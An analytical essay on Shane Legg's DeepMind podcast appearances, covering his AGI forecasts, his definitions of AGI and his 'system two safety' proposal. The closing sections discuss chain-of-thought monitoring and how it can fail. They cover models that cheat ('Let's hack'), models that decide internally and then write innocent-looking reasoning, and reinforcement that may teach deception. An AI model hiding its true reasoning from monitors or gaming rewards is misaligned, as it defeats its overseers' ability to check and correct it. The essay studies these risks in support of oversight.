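# Shane Legg's conversations with Hannah Fry on DeepMind: The Podcast

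## Legg's forecasts from 2009 and the 2022 episode

Shane Legg is a machine learning researcher from New Zealand who founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. Legg is Chief AGI Scientist of the combined company, Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI with general ability rather than skill at one kind of task, such as chess. Researchers disagree about how much ability counts as general. Legg is also joint head of the DeepMind Institute, which opened in September 2026 to study the effects of AGI on society, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 published that article, which drew on an interview in the Financial Times.

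Legg has twice discussed AGI on *DeepMind: The Podcast*, which DeepMind commissions and Hannah Fry presents. Fry is a mathematician and BBC broadcaster who was a professor at University College London when the second season came out. *The road to AGI*, released on 15 February 2022, is a produced feature in which Legg shares the time with several colleagues. *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, released on 11 December 2025, is a 48-minute conversation between only Legg and Fry. DeepMind's episode list for the first two seasons names him beside no other episode, and the notes to the 2025 conversation link to the 2022 episode. Fry says in 2025 that they last spoke "five years ago", though the two releases are less than four years apart.

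Fry closes the 2025 episode by remarking that Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, has "had a habit of being right in the past". The company's own podcast is useful for learning what he thinks, but it is a poor way to judge whether he is right. Readers can check his early forecasts because he put them in writing.

### Where the name came from

In the 2025 episode, Legg recalls a conversation with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher he had worked with, who wanted to write a book about the old ambition of building thinking machines. Most AI at the time did one thing, such as playing poker. Legg suggested that if generality was the point, Goertzel should put the word "general" in the name. He says he was thinking of a field of study, not a particular kind of machine.

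Goertzel gives his own account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a collection of papers. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he preferred it to the other suggestions and began using it well beyond the book.

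Neither man knew that Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, had got there first. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) is a paper about arms races. It warns that self-replicating factories and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could push rival powers towards striking first. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Legg says on the podcast that this is close in flavour to his own present definition. (A machine transcript of the episode prints Gubrud as "Michael Brudd", which makes the reference hard to trace.)

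Legg did not define AGI at first. People online took up the term and soon began asking when AGI would arrive, treating it as a thing rather than a field. He now thinks that leaving it undefined was perhaps a mistake. The lack of a definition makes his forecasts harder to score, because the early ones gave dates for "roughly human level AGI" without a test for whether it had arrived.

### The forecasts of 2009 and 2011

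Legg wrote the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* in the last days of 2009, when he was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. He first plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and extended the line, which reached about 10^18 operations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the open question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms.

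Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain uses reinforcement learning (learning from reward), and in particular temporal difference learning, in which the learner corrects each prediction of reward by comparing it with the next one. Engineers already understood that method, so Legg concluded that people could build parts of the one general intelligence known to work. He wrote in the comments that each such hint left designers with a smaller space to search. He thought the cortex would be harder. He expected little help from neuroscientists there for at least five years, and guessed that within ten, machine learning would produce generative models powerful enough to do the cortex's job. That guess now looks respectable, because large language models are generative models of sequences and arrived roughly on that schedule, though they don't rely on the techniques Legg listed.

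Legg wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for ten years. When he tried to write down a whole probability distribution, its mode (the single most likely year) was still about 2025. Its expected value (the probability-weighted average of all the possible years) was 2028, because the years from 2030 to 2040 held enough probability to raise the average. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He added that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did.

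Carl Shulman, who works on the risks of advanced AI, was the first reader to reply, and he questioned Legg's range. He pointed out that people as clever and well informed as Legg disagreed with him, so to be 90% confident in an eighteen-year window, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that hardly anyone followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, that the few he had asked gave similar dates, and that there was quite likely a selection bias in whom he asked. Of Tenenbaum he wrote, "Let's hope that he's right." Legg's reply is candid but doesn't answer the objection, because agreement among a handful of like-minded people is weak support for so narrow a range.

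In an email interview about AI risk in June 2011, Legg was asked by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel read that sentence back to him in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023).

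A log-normal distribution is one in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. The waiting time itself then has a short left side and a long right tail. Two numbers fix the whole curve, so Legg's sentence contains more than it spells out. Count in years from the start of 2012, and the mode is 13 and the mean 16. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, then

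- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode leaves exp(1.5σ²), so σ² = ln(16/13)/1.5, which is about 0.138, and σ is about 0.37. The median, the date with even odds on either side, comes out at 14.9 years, or late 2026. The 10% and 90% points lie 1.28σ below and above the median on the logarithmic scale. Set beside the answers Legg had given six months earlier, they look like this:

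| Chance that AGI has arrived | Emailed interview, June 2011 | Log-normal curve, December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2018 | about 2021 |
| 50% | 2028 | late 2026 |
| 90% | 2050 | about 2036 |

The curve and the interview agree to within a year or two in the middle row but not in the bottom row. The curve gives a 10% chance that AGI still doesn't exist in 2036, and a chance of more than 99% that it has arrived by 2050. In the interview, Legg left a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. His two forecasts from the same year therefore give different latest plausible dates, 2036 and 2050. Perhaps he chose the log-normal for its general shape and never worked out the tail.

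When Fry asks in 2025 whether he still gives even odds by 2028, Legg says yes and adds that "you can see that on my blog from 2009". The 2009 post gives 2028 as the mean of his forecast, but the 50% figure first appears in the June 2011 interview. "50% by 2028" is still a fair summary of what he believed in 2009. If anything it is a little cautious, because the median of a distribution skewed this way normally falls between the mode and the mean, which would put his even-odds date between 2025 and 2028.

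Legg's post of December 2011 also forecast an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had most of those abilities in separate systems, but nobody had combined them. The closest match is probably Gato, a single DeepMind model from 2022 that handled images, video games and physical actions. Legg had the direction right but was more than two years early, and his own company was unusually well placed to fulfil the forecast.

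### The 2022 episode

When Legg first talked to Fry, AGI had only recently become a respectable subject. *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), a set of timestamped quotations from the season, quotes him recalling that ten or twelve years earlier the idea was "lunatic fringe". He says people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away, and that some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. Legg's comments under his 2009 post support this account. He wrote there that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would think them cranks.

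Fry then asks for the date, and his answer is looser than anything he had written:

- he had always felt that there was about a 50-50 chance "somewhere around 2030-ish", and still did;
- if the next ten years brought as much progress as the last ten, there was "maybe" some chance of AGI within a decade;
- failing that, "say three decades or so".

Taken literally, these do not quite fit together. Even odds by 2030 would make AGI within a decade of February 2022 more likely than not, a much stronger claim than "maybe there's some chance". He was speaking off the cuff, and the safest reading is that his central date was still near 2030 but he allowed for a long wait if AGI did not arrive by then. Three decades from 2022 is 2052, close to the 90% date in the emailed interview and well past the 90% date on the log-normal curve. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Fry in an episode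 a month later that he would not be very surprised to see AGI in the next decade or two, so Legg was not alone in his view within the company.

Fry next asks what AGI will look like. The excerpts record only that Legg "answers at length", so they don't show what he meant by AGI when he gave it even odds in February 2022. The question also appears in the episode's notes, and Fry refers back to Legg's "vision for what AGI might look like" when they meet again in 2025.

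Much of the rest of the episode is about method, on which DeepMind's researchers disagree. David Silver, who led much of the company's work on games, argues that reinforcement learning alone might be enough to reach general intelligence, because almost any reward will do in a rich enough environment. Raia Hadsell, then director of robotics, doubts that anyone can design a reward so all-consuming that it would drive a system to learn everything else. Silver concedes that he can offer no guarantee. Fry's main example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being told the rules. In the emailed interview in 2011, Legg had named a similar milestone that would lead him to expect human-level AI within five years. He described a machine that learned a very wide range of games from raw perception and carried its understanding from one to another. MuZero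 managed a fair range of games but learned each one from scratch.

### 2028 again

Legg was more precise in his interview with Patel, which the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 26 October 2023. He returned to a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more. He would not be surprised if it took longer, since research often runs into unexpected problems, but he saw none that looked unsolvable with some years of work. He imagined someone telling him in 2029 that he was wrong, and replying, "Come on, I said 50% chance." That reply is fair, because a single outcome cannot refute a forecast of even odds. The ranges he gave in 2009 and 2011 are therefore more useful for judging him than the headline year.

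The argument Legg gives Patel differs from the one in his 2009 post, which uses neuroscience where this one uses the growth of data. He says he formed his view around 2001, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for decades. That growth would raise the value of algorithms able to use both at scale, so people would look for them, and each success would attract more investment. He expected that some time in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that this would begin to unlock AGI. By 2023, he thought this first step had happened. Legg may well have held both arguments all along, but later events have supported the data argument, and the evidence that he held it early is his own recollection.

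Repeating the same date can still amount to a change in forecast, because every year that passes without AGI should push the remaining probability later. Legg's curve from December 2011 shows by how much. Let F(t) be the probability it gives to AGI arriving by time t. Given that AGI has not yet arrived, the new even-odds date is the t at which F(t) equals (1 + F(now))/2. In February 2022, when F(now) was about 0.15, that date was the start of 2028, so Legg's "2030-ish" was slightly later than the curve implied. In October 2023, when F(now) was about 0.26, it was the end of 2028. Legg's forecast to Patel that month, a year after the release of ChatGPT, almost exactly matched what the curve implied with no news at all. By December 2025, the same calculation gives 2030, so when Legg told Fry that month that he still held to 2028, he was forecasting an earlier arrival than his 2011 curve implied.

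## The 2025 episode: what counts as AGI and when it will come

Fry begins the December 2025 conversation by asking whether today's systems show little sparks of AGI. Legg thinks they show "a lot more than sparks", but he doesn't call them AGI, and he spends much of the first half of the episode explaining why.

Legg describes AGI on a scale. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI covers everything human cognition can achieve, including the feats of exceptional people, such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony. Superintelligence lies far beyond that. Legg has tried several times to define it and has found a serious problem each time.

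Legg sets the bar for minimal AGI at the typical person because a system that met a lower bar could still fail at things we expect of people. Many people would fail a much higher bar, and he takes it for granted that people have general intelligence. Since the typical person isn't a Mozart or an Einstein, he doesn't think minimal AGI would necessarily transform the world. He treats it as a historical moment, when machines first belong in a similar category to human minds. It also wouldn't prove that researchers know how to reach full AGI, because the methods that produce ordinary competence may not be enough to produce a theory like general relativity.

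Legg co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI systems by performance and generality. In a simplified version of its table on the blog Zbigatron, a general system counts as "Emerging AGI" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and the examples include ChatGPT and Llama 2. "Competent AGI" requires at least the median performance of skilled adults, and no system had reached it. Minimal AGI falls roughly between these levels. It requires the performance of typical people rather than skilled ones, but Legg says that systems far better than the original ChatGPT have not reached it.

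The DeepMind Institute, which Legg helps to run, sets a higher standard for AGI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, its directors define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They concede that AI can't yet do certain simple things, but they expect it to catch up soon. The brain's capabilities presumably include Einstein's, so this definition is close to Legg's full AGI. His best-known forecast, however, is for minimal AGI, and someone who reads both the forecast and the institute's essay could easily think they refer to the same thing.

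Fry puts some rival definitions of AGI to Legg. One is a high score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions across many subjects. Another is that an AI trained as a chef should be able to cook in a kitchen it has never seen. A third is that an AI should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Legg first objects to the money test, saying that many people would struggle to pass it and that a trading program might pass while being incapable of anything else. He says fixed lists of tasks have a related problem, because developers can build a system that does everything on the list but still can't do basic things that almost anybody can. He doesn't address the kitchen test separately, but the same objection applies to it. Cooking also requires hands, which a definition limited to cognition leaves out.

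### The two-stage test

Legg proposes a test based on his own definition. Testers first assemble a suite of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how well people typically do. The AI must manage every one. If it passes, a team spends a month or two, or longer, looking for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, using any method it likes, including looking inside the system. If the team finds such a task, the AI fails. If it finds nothing after a few months, Legg would say that for most practical purposes minimal AGI has arrived. The search makes up for the weakness of fixed lists, because developers can't prepare a system for tasks that nobody has chosen yet.

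Taken literally, the suite of tasks is almost impossible to pass. A system with a 99.9% chance of success on each of 5,000 independent tasks would complete them all less than 1% of the time. No person could do it either, since people make mistakes. Legg presumably means that the AI should do each kind of task about as reliably as people do. That is reasonable, but testers would then need to know how often people fail as well as whether they can succeed.

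The word "typical" causes a subtler problem. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare AI with people. Legg is the last of the paper's thirteen authors. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and plot where each system falls within the human range. They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample.

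That is true of each faculty taken separately, but very few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one. A median bar therefore conflicts with Legg's reason for keeping the bar low, which was that ordinary people should be able to clear it. On the podcast he moves between what people can "typically" do and what "almost anybody" can do. "Almost anybody" is the better standard, because failing on one faculty means failing the whole test.

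The profile that Burnell and colleagues propose is also more forgiving than Legg's test in one respect, because a system could fail some tasks within a faculty and still score above the median on that faculty overall. They are stricter about procedure, and ask for private questions and for independent auditors to check both the tasks and the results. Legg doesn't tell Fry who would appoint the team that searches for failures. This matters because a developer's own staff have little reason to look hard for a flaw that would stop their employer from claiming to have built AGI.

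"Cognitive" is easier to define, at least where it affects today's systems. It clearly excludes strength and dexterity. Legg counts reasoning about pictures as cognitive, though vision could be a borderline case. Perception and attention are also both on the list of ten faculties, so a system that can't count what it sees does not qualify as AGI.

Legg allows the team searching for failures to use only tasks that people can typically do. This excludes tricks that also fool people, such as the illusions and errors of judgement that psychologists have found catch almost everyone. Without that limit, the search might seem unfair, since a determined team can find failures in anybody. The test also ignores everything machines do better than people. Legg intends this, because the question is whether machines have caught up with people on the full range of tasks people can typically do. A bigger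 difficulty is that a pass would depend on the team's skill and how long it searched, so two teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

Nobody can yet run even the first stage properly. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so their answers may be in the training data.

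### The weaknesses Legg named

Legg told Fry that AI was already far better than people at languages and general knowledge, but still did some things badly. One was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills over an extended period, as a person does in a new job. Another was reasoning about pictures. When people see a red car and a blue car, they understand that the blue one may look smaller only because it is further away, but AI often got this wrong. It also struggled with diagrams of nodes joined by lines. People count the lines at a node by moving their attention from one line to the next, which the models weren't good at.

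He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of this. For visual reasoning, he thought part of the answer was to train on more data of the right kind. Continual learning would need changes to the design. A system might store new information in something like an episodic memory (a person's memory of particular events) and later train it back into the underlying model. He said AI was also still below human level on a long tail of other tasks, which he expected developers to work through over a few years.

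Vision results from 2026 support Legg on both the weakness and the progress. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has the bleakest results. It covers 17 kinds of visual task, many of them close to his diagram example, such as counting regions, tangled loops or connected parts. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 9 of 85 questions right, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores show what models could do in mid-2026, not at the end of the year.

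Google researchers published a more recent test on 24 November. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, collected 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers ran 18 models on each question several times. The same results look very different depending on how one scores them:

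- on a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly;
- given four tries, they could solve every family;
- when they had to get all the variants right on repeated attempts, they averaged about 86%.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on the strictest measure, 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could do within four tries and what it did every time.

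Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Legg had described nearly the same faults a year earlier. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. That fits Legg's view that visual reasoning needs the right training data, though it doesn't prove it.

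The exam is a poor guide to how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because its makers chose questions that are hard for AI. At least one of five models from spring 2026 had to fail each seed question at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd for a system that good at other things. This selection is not a flaw for Legg's purposes, since in his second stage people look for this kind of question. The researchers found theirs without spending months studying the inside of any model, and they are running a contest until 15 December for the public to find more.

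On this evidence, the top five models pass Legg's test if a system only has to be capable of each task, because they solve everything within four tries, but none passes if it has to succeed every time. Legg leans towards the stricter reading, since he told Fry that closing the gaps would make AI "a lot more reliable". But people aren't perfectly consistent either. The three who took the July exam each got a few questions wrong, and a fair comparison would hold people to the same strict measure. Reliability also matters in practice because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will fail more often than not at a 23-step job.

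Models have more or less caught up with people on everyday reasoning in text. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and common-sense puzzles on which nine people averaged 83.7%. The team behind it used to state on its website that people outperformed every model tested, but has since struck out that line.

There is much less evidence about continual learning. The closest is ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out by playing. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% in another set-up, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter. The software around a model can evidently matter as much as the model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system,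 including its tools, and they accept that its measured intelligence will then depend partly on those tools.

The notes resemble the first half of Legg's remedy, a store of new information that the system can consult. They don't address the second half, because writing notes doesn't change the underlying model. Learning a game in one sitting also falls far short of learning a job over several months. Of the weaknesses Legg named, this is the one he called "incredibly important" and the one researchers are least able to measure.

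### The forecast, and the claim that AGI has arrived

Legg told Fry that minimal AGI "could be one year, it could be five years" away, and guessed about two. He confirmed that he still gave it even odds of arriving by 2028. He thought full AGI would follow three to six years after minimal AGI and would come within a decade.

Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis may be more optimistic. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis said in August 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. He meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. If passing the test takes a discovery like Einstein's, Hassabis expects something like full AGI by 2029, at least a year earlier than the dates Legg gives.

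Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 had become much bolder by the standard of his own 2011 log-normal curve, though Fry praises him for his consistency. The curve gave AGI a 43% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 57% chance of arriving before 2028, a difference of 14 points. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the first 43% is ruled out and 57% remains, so the chance of AGI before 2028 is 14/57, or about 25%. The chance by the end of 2028 is 36%. Legg's 50% is higher than both figures, so he had become more confident than his old curve implied, whichever way one reads "by 2028". His guess of about two years suggests that he meant the start of 2028, in which case his figure was double the curve's.

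Legg stated the curve in a single sentence, so relying on its exact shape would be unwise. But his 2011 email interview supports the same conclusion. In it, he gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. If the probability rose steadily between those dates, the chance of AGI before 2028, given none by the end of 2025, is only about 14%.

The dispute over whether AGI had already arrived began in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that we were now in the AGI era. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also said that AGI had arrived, citing Astra as evidence. Legg disagreed with both, according to 凤凰网科技's report on his Financial Times interview, and kept his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

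Legg based his argument partly on OpenAI's own definition of AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He thought that Astra, though impressive, didn't meet it. There was little public evidence to settle the question. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had highlighted Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 but had published no result for it on GDPval, the company's own test of real job tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar games, so a high score, though remarkable, doesn't show that a system can do most people's jobs.

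Legg told Fry that within some years AI would be so capable in so many ways that people would call it AGI and worry less about definitions. Nine months later, Brockman and Huang were already calling it AGI, but people were still arguing about definitions.

On 25 November 2026, the day after his colleagues published Humanity's First Exam, Legg posted a higher figure: 65% before 2028. Here are his three statements beside the chances that the 2011 curve gives for the same dates, assuming in each case that AGI has not yet arrived:

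| Date of statement | Legg's forecast | Old curve, before 2028 | Old curve, by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 25% | 36% |
| September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | 17% | 30% |
| 25 November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | 15% | 28% |

Moving from 15% to 65% requires evidence about ten times as likely to appear if AGI is coming before 2028 as if it isn't. The progress of the past few years may well provide evidence that strong, which would justify the change. But Legg kept the date and became much surer of it, so "he has said 2028 all along" is a misleading description.

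He may also have changed what the date refers to. In 2009 he was forecasting "roughly human level AGI", and by 2025 he was forecasting minimal AGI. If the earlier phrase meant something like full AGI, his expected date for it has slipped from 2028 into the early 2030s, and the change of term makes the delay easy to miss.

The best reply is that "roughly human level" more naturally describes an ordinary person than a genius. Legg was also already using his current definition when he spoke to Patel in 2023. The word "minimal" makes the standard sound laxer than it is, since a single failure is enough to miss it. His response to Astra in September 2026 also supports him. He had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, and he could have used Astra to announce that it had come and they were wrong, but he said it was too early. This would be stronger evidence that his standard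 has stayed the same if Astra had been DeepMind's model rather than a competitor's.

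## The 2025 episode: superintelligence and how to make AI safe

Legg doesn't expect progress to stop once AI can do everything that people can. In the 2025 Google DeepMind episode, Fry asks whether AI will produce scientific theories beyond any that humans have managed. He thinks it will, "based on computation", and compares the human brain with a data centre on four measures:

| Measure | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
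|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 10 million |

Legg says the data centre leads by six to eight orders of magnitude on every measure. He asks whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible and answers "absolutely not".

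These figures strongly support the idea that intelligence greater than ours is physically possible. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits inside a skull and runs on what its owner can find to eat, and it would be an odd coincidence if those limits were also the limits of intelligence. But the figures don't show how much more intelligent a machine without those limits would be, because power and weight measure only what goes into it. The advantage in speed is also smaller than it looks, because a data centre is so much bigger than a brain. At Legg's speeds, a signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in five thousandths of a second and a 300-metre building in a millionth of a second. So although the signal travels ten million times faster in the building, it gets from end to end only 5,000 times faster.

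Legg accepts that turning hardware into intelligence also takes algorithms, and he expects AI to pull ahead as people learn more about how to build it. Even with good algorithms, more computing power may bring diminishing returns. If every extra step in a search doubles the number of possibilities, ten million times as much computation extends the search by only about 23 steps, unless someone finds a cleverer method. In his 2011 email interview, Legg wrote that even theoretically optimal algorithms might gain less and less from more computing power, and added, "We just don't know." He still allows for this in 2025, when he wonders whether computational complexity might leave a superintelligence not much better than people at some things.

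He is less definite about how the change would happen. In 2011 he suspected that a human team would scale a human-level machine well beyond us, and that the machine would probably start improving itself only after that. In 2025 he lists "quickly, slowly, never" as possible answers, shortly before saying he does think we are heading for superintelligence.

### System two safety

Legg fears that global competition may make it impossible to stop the development of superintelligence. In that case, he says, people need to work out how to make it "super ethical". His proposal borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished fast, instinctive thinking (system one) from slow, deliberate thinking (system two). Legg wants an AI that faces a moral choice to reason it through in writing and act on its conclusion instead of the first answer it produces.

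Legg's example is a lie that saves a life. Lying is generally wrong, but suppose that some bad people are coming to get someone and a lie would send them away. The steps he describes would go roughly like this:

1. The AI sets out the situation, including who is asking and what they probably intend.
2. It lists the possible actions, which are to tell the truth, say nothing or lie.
3. It predicts the consequences of each. The truth would probably cost a life, silence might give the hiding place away, and a lie would probably work.
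4. It weighs the options against the ethical norms that its developers have given it, under which lying is bad but helping a killer is far worse.
5. It chooses to lie.

Legg calls this system two safety and says that some people call it chain of thought monitoring. The first name fits the AI's deliberation about ethics, and the second fits people reading its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts). Legg's plan needs both the deliberation and the monitoring, though either could happen without the other.

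Legg thinks an AI should in principle become more ethical than people if developers can make its reasoning "really, really tight" and give it a strong understanding of the ethics they want. It would apply its principles more consistently and might reason about them at a superhuman level. He also hopes its ethics would improve as its intelligence grew, because it would use the same abilities for both.

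Fry asks how anyone could make sure the system reasons in the right direction. Saving as many lives as possible is a decent rule for a driverless car, she says, but a doctor can't sacrifice one healthy patient to save five others. Legg replies that nobody can guarantee everything, just as no honest surgeon will call an operation 100% safe. That is true, but Fry was asking about systematic errors in reasoning, which are different from a surgeon's rare accidents. The example of the lie raises the same problem, because an AI that can reason its way past "don't lie" can reason its way past other rules, and anyone who wants it to lie can just claim that a lie would save a life.

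Some people who discussed Legg's ideas online had a related complaint, that he would make AI more consequentialist, meaning readier to judge actions by their results. Others replied that an AI can also deliberate about whether an action breaks a fixed rule. Legg's method allows rules that no good outcome can override, but somebody has to choose them. He told Patel in 2023 that choosing an AI's ethics was a job for society and ethicists, not a technical problem.

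### The 2023 talk and its critics

Legg had presented the plan to safety researchers in December 2023, in a five-minute talk titled *System Two Safety* (Legg, 2023). He suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be "to do the obvious thing", and invited the audience to tell him afterwards why this was a terrible idea. His standard was a competent, highly ethical person. He said we should aim higher, but that such a person at least wouldn't try to turn the world into paperclips.

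He then named three properties that any safe AGI must have. It needs a model of the world at least as good as a person's, including an understanding of people and their values. It also needs equally robust reasoning, because a powerful agent that is unreliable in either respect will make mistakes that no competent person would. Finally, its developers must clearly specify the values and ethics it should follow. Legg thought future models might well meet the first two requirements within a few years. He didn't think the specification would be too hard either, provided people wanted fairly normal human values, because the model's knowledge would already include them. Developers could then build a "cognitive loop" around the model that made it consult its knowledge, values and reasoning before each action.

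The talk's critics pointed out that Legg requires developers to tell the agent which values to follow, but nothing on his list ensures that it follows them. An AI can understand ethics well without being motivated by it, as a clever fraudster can.

Patel had pressed Legg on the same point two months earlier. He said that a model that has read Mao's books understands Maoist ethics, and asked what would make it act on the ethics its developers picked instead. Legg answered that developers would have to specify the principles and then check that the system followed them at least as consistently as a group of human experts would. He also argued that a superhuman system should preserve its values, because undermining them would be inconsistent. That argument assumes the system already acts on those values, but Patel was asking how to make it do so. When Patel suggested that rewarding good behaviour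 might teach a model to deceive, Legg agreed that reinforcement had dangers and said that checking the model's reasoning was more robust.

Defenders of the proposal have a better reply than the one Legg gave. A language model would receive instructions in plain words and draft a plan, and a separate review would check the draft against the instructions before anything happens. A different model could do the reviewing, and people could look over the results. Developers would then rely more on a sound procedure than on the model's good motives. This makes the problem easier but doesn't remove it, because the reviewer is also a model that somebody has to trust, and it can reject a bad plan only if the draft reveals its purpose.

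Another objection is that one safe system doesn't stop other people from building or using a dangerous one. Attackers may have the advantage, particularly over an AI whose makers have limited it for safety. One reply is that defence would require ethical AI anyway, so the sooner it exists the better. Legg's talk was also only about how to build a safe agent, which would be valuable even if the other problems remained. But his premise that competition may make superintelligence unstoppable strengthens the objection, because a developer in a race has a reason to skip any ethical deliberation that slows its product down.

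By 2025 Legg had added a qualification, telling Fry that people have to check that the visible reasoning accurately reflects what the system "is really trying to do". He wanted interpretability research, which looks directly at the activity inside a model, to provide further reassurance. This would also help people tell whether an AI had intended harm. Legg could accept a harmful side effect from an AI that had tried its best in a tricky situation, but deliberate harm would be "a whole different thing". He also wanted developers to monitor systems after release and withdraw them if failures went beyond what was acceptable. The 2023 talk included none of this, though he had told Patel that people should constantly examine the decisions and reasoning of any system in use.

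### Whether people can read an AI's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) examines how far people can rely on chains of thought. Legg is one of its about forty authors, who come from most of the leading AI companies and several safety organisations. The paper gives two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal what a model is doing. Models have to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks, and they often do so even when they don't have to.

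This second reason comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. To carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom, the model has to write it down and read it in again. A long chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Since the model learned to write from human language, people can usually understand this text. Developers have also mostly rewarded models for their final answers, not their reasoning. Training has therefore done little to make the reasoning look innocent, and models about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack".

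A problem for system two safety is that a moral choice may not be hard enough to require written reasoning. Planning a long cyberattack probably takes more steps than a model can manage without writing, but deciding to lie may not. A model could decide internally and then write a respectable justification, as people do. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that an innocent-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

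Legg's plan also contains a possible conflict. He wants developers to make the AI's ethical reasoning very good, but doing so may make that reasoning less reliable as evidence of how the AI decides. The natural way to improve the reasoning is to train it directly, and training a model to produce reasoning that looks right may teach it to write what its trainers like, whatever is really driving its decisions. The paper lists this among the ways chains of thought could stop being informative, but doesn't rule the practice out, because such training might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify some loss of visibility. Nobody yet knows how much of this training a model can undergo before its reasoning stops being useful as evidence.

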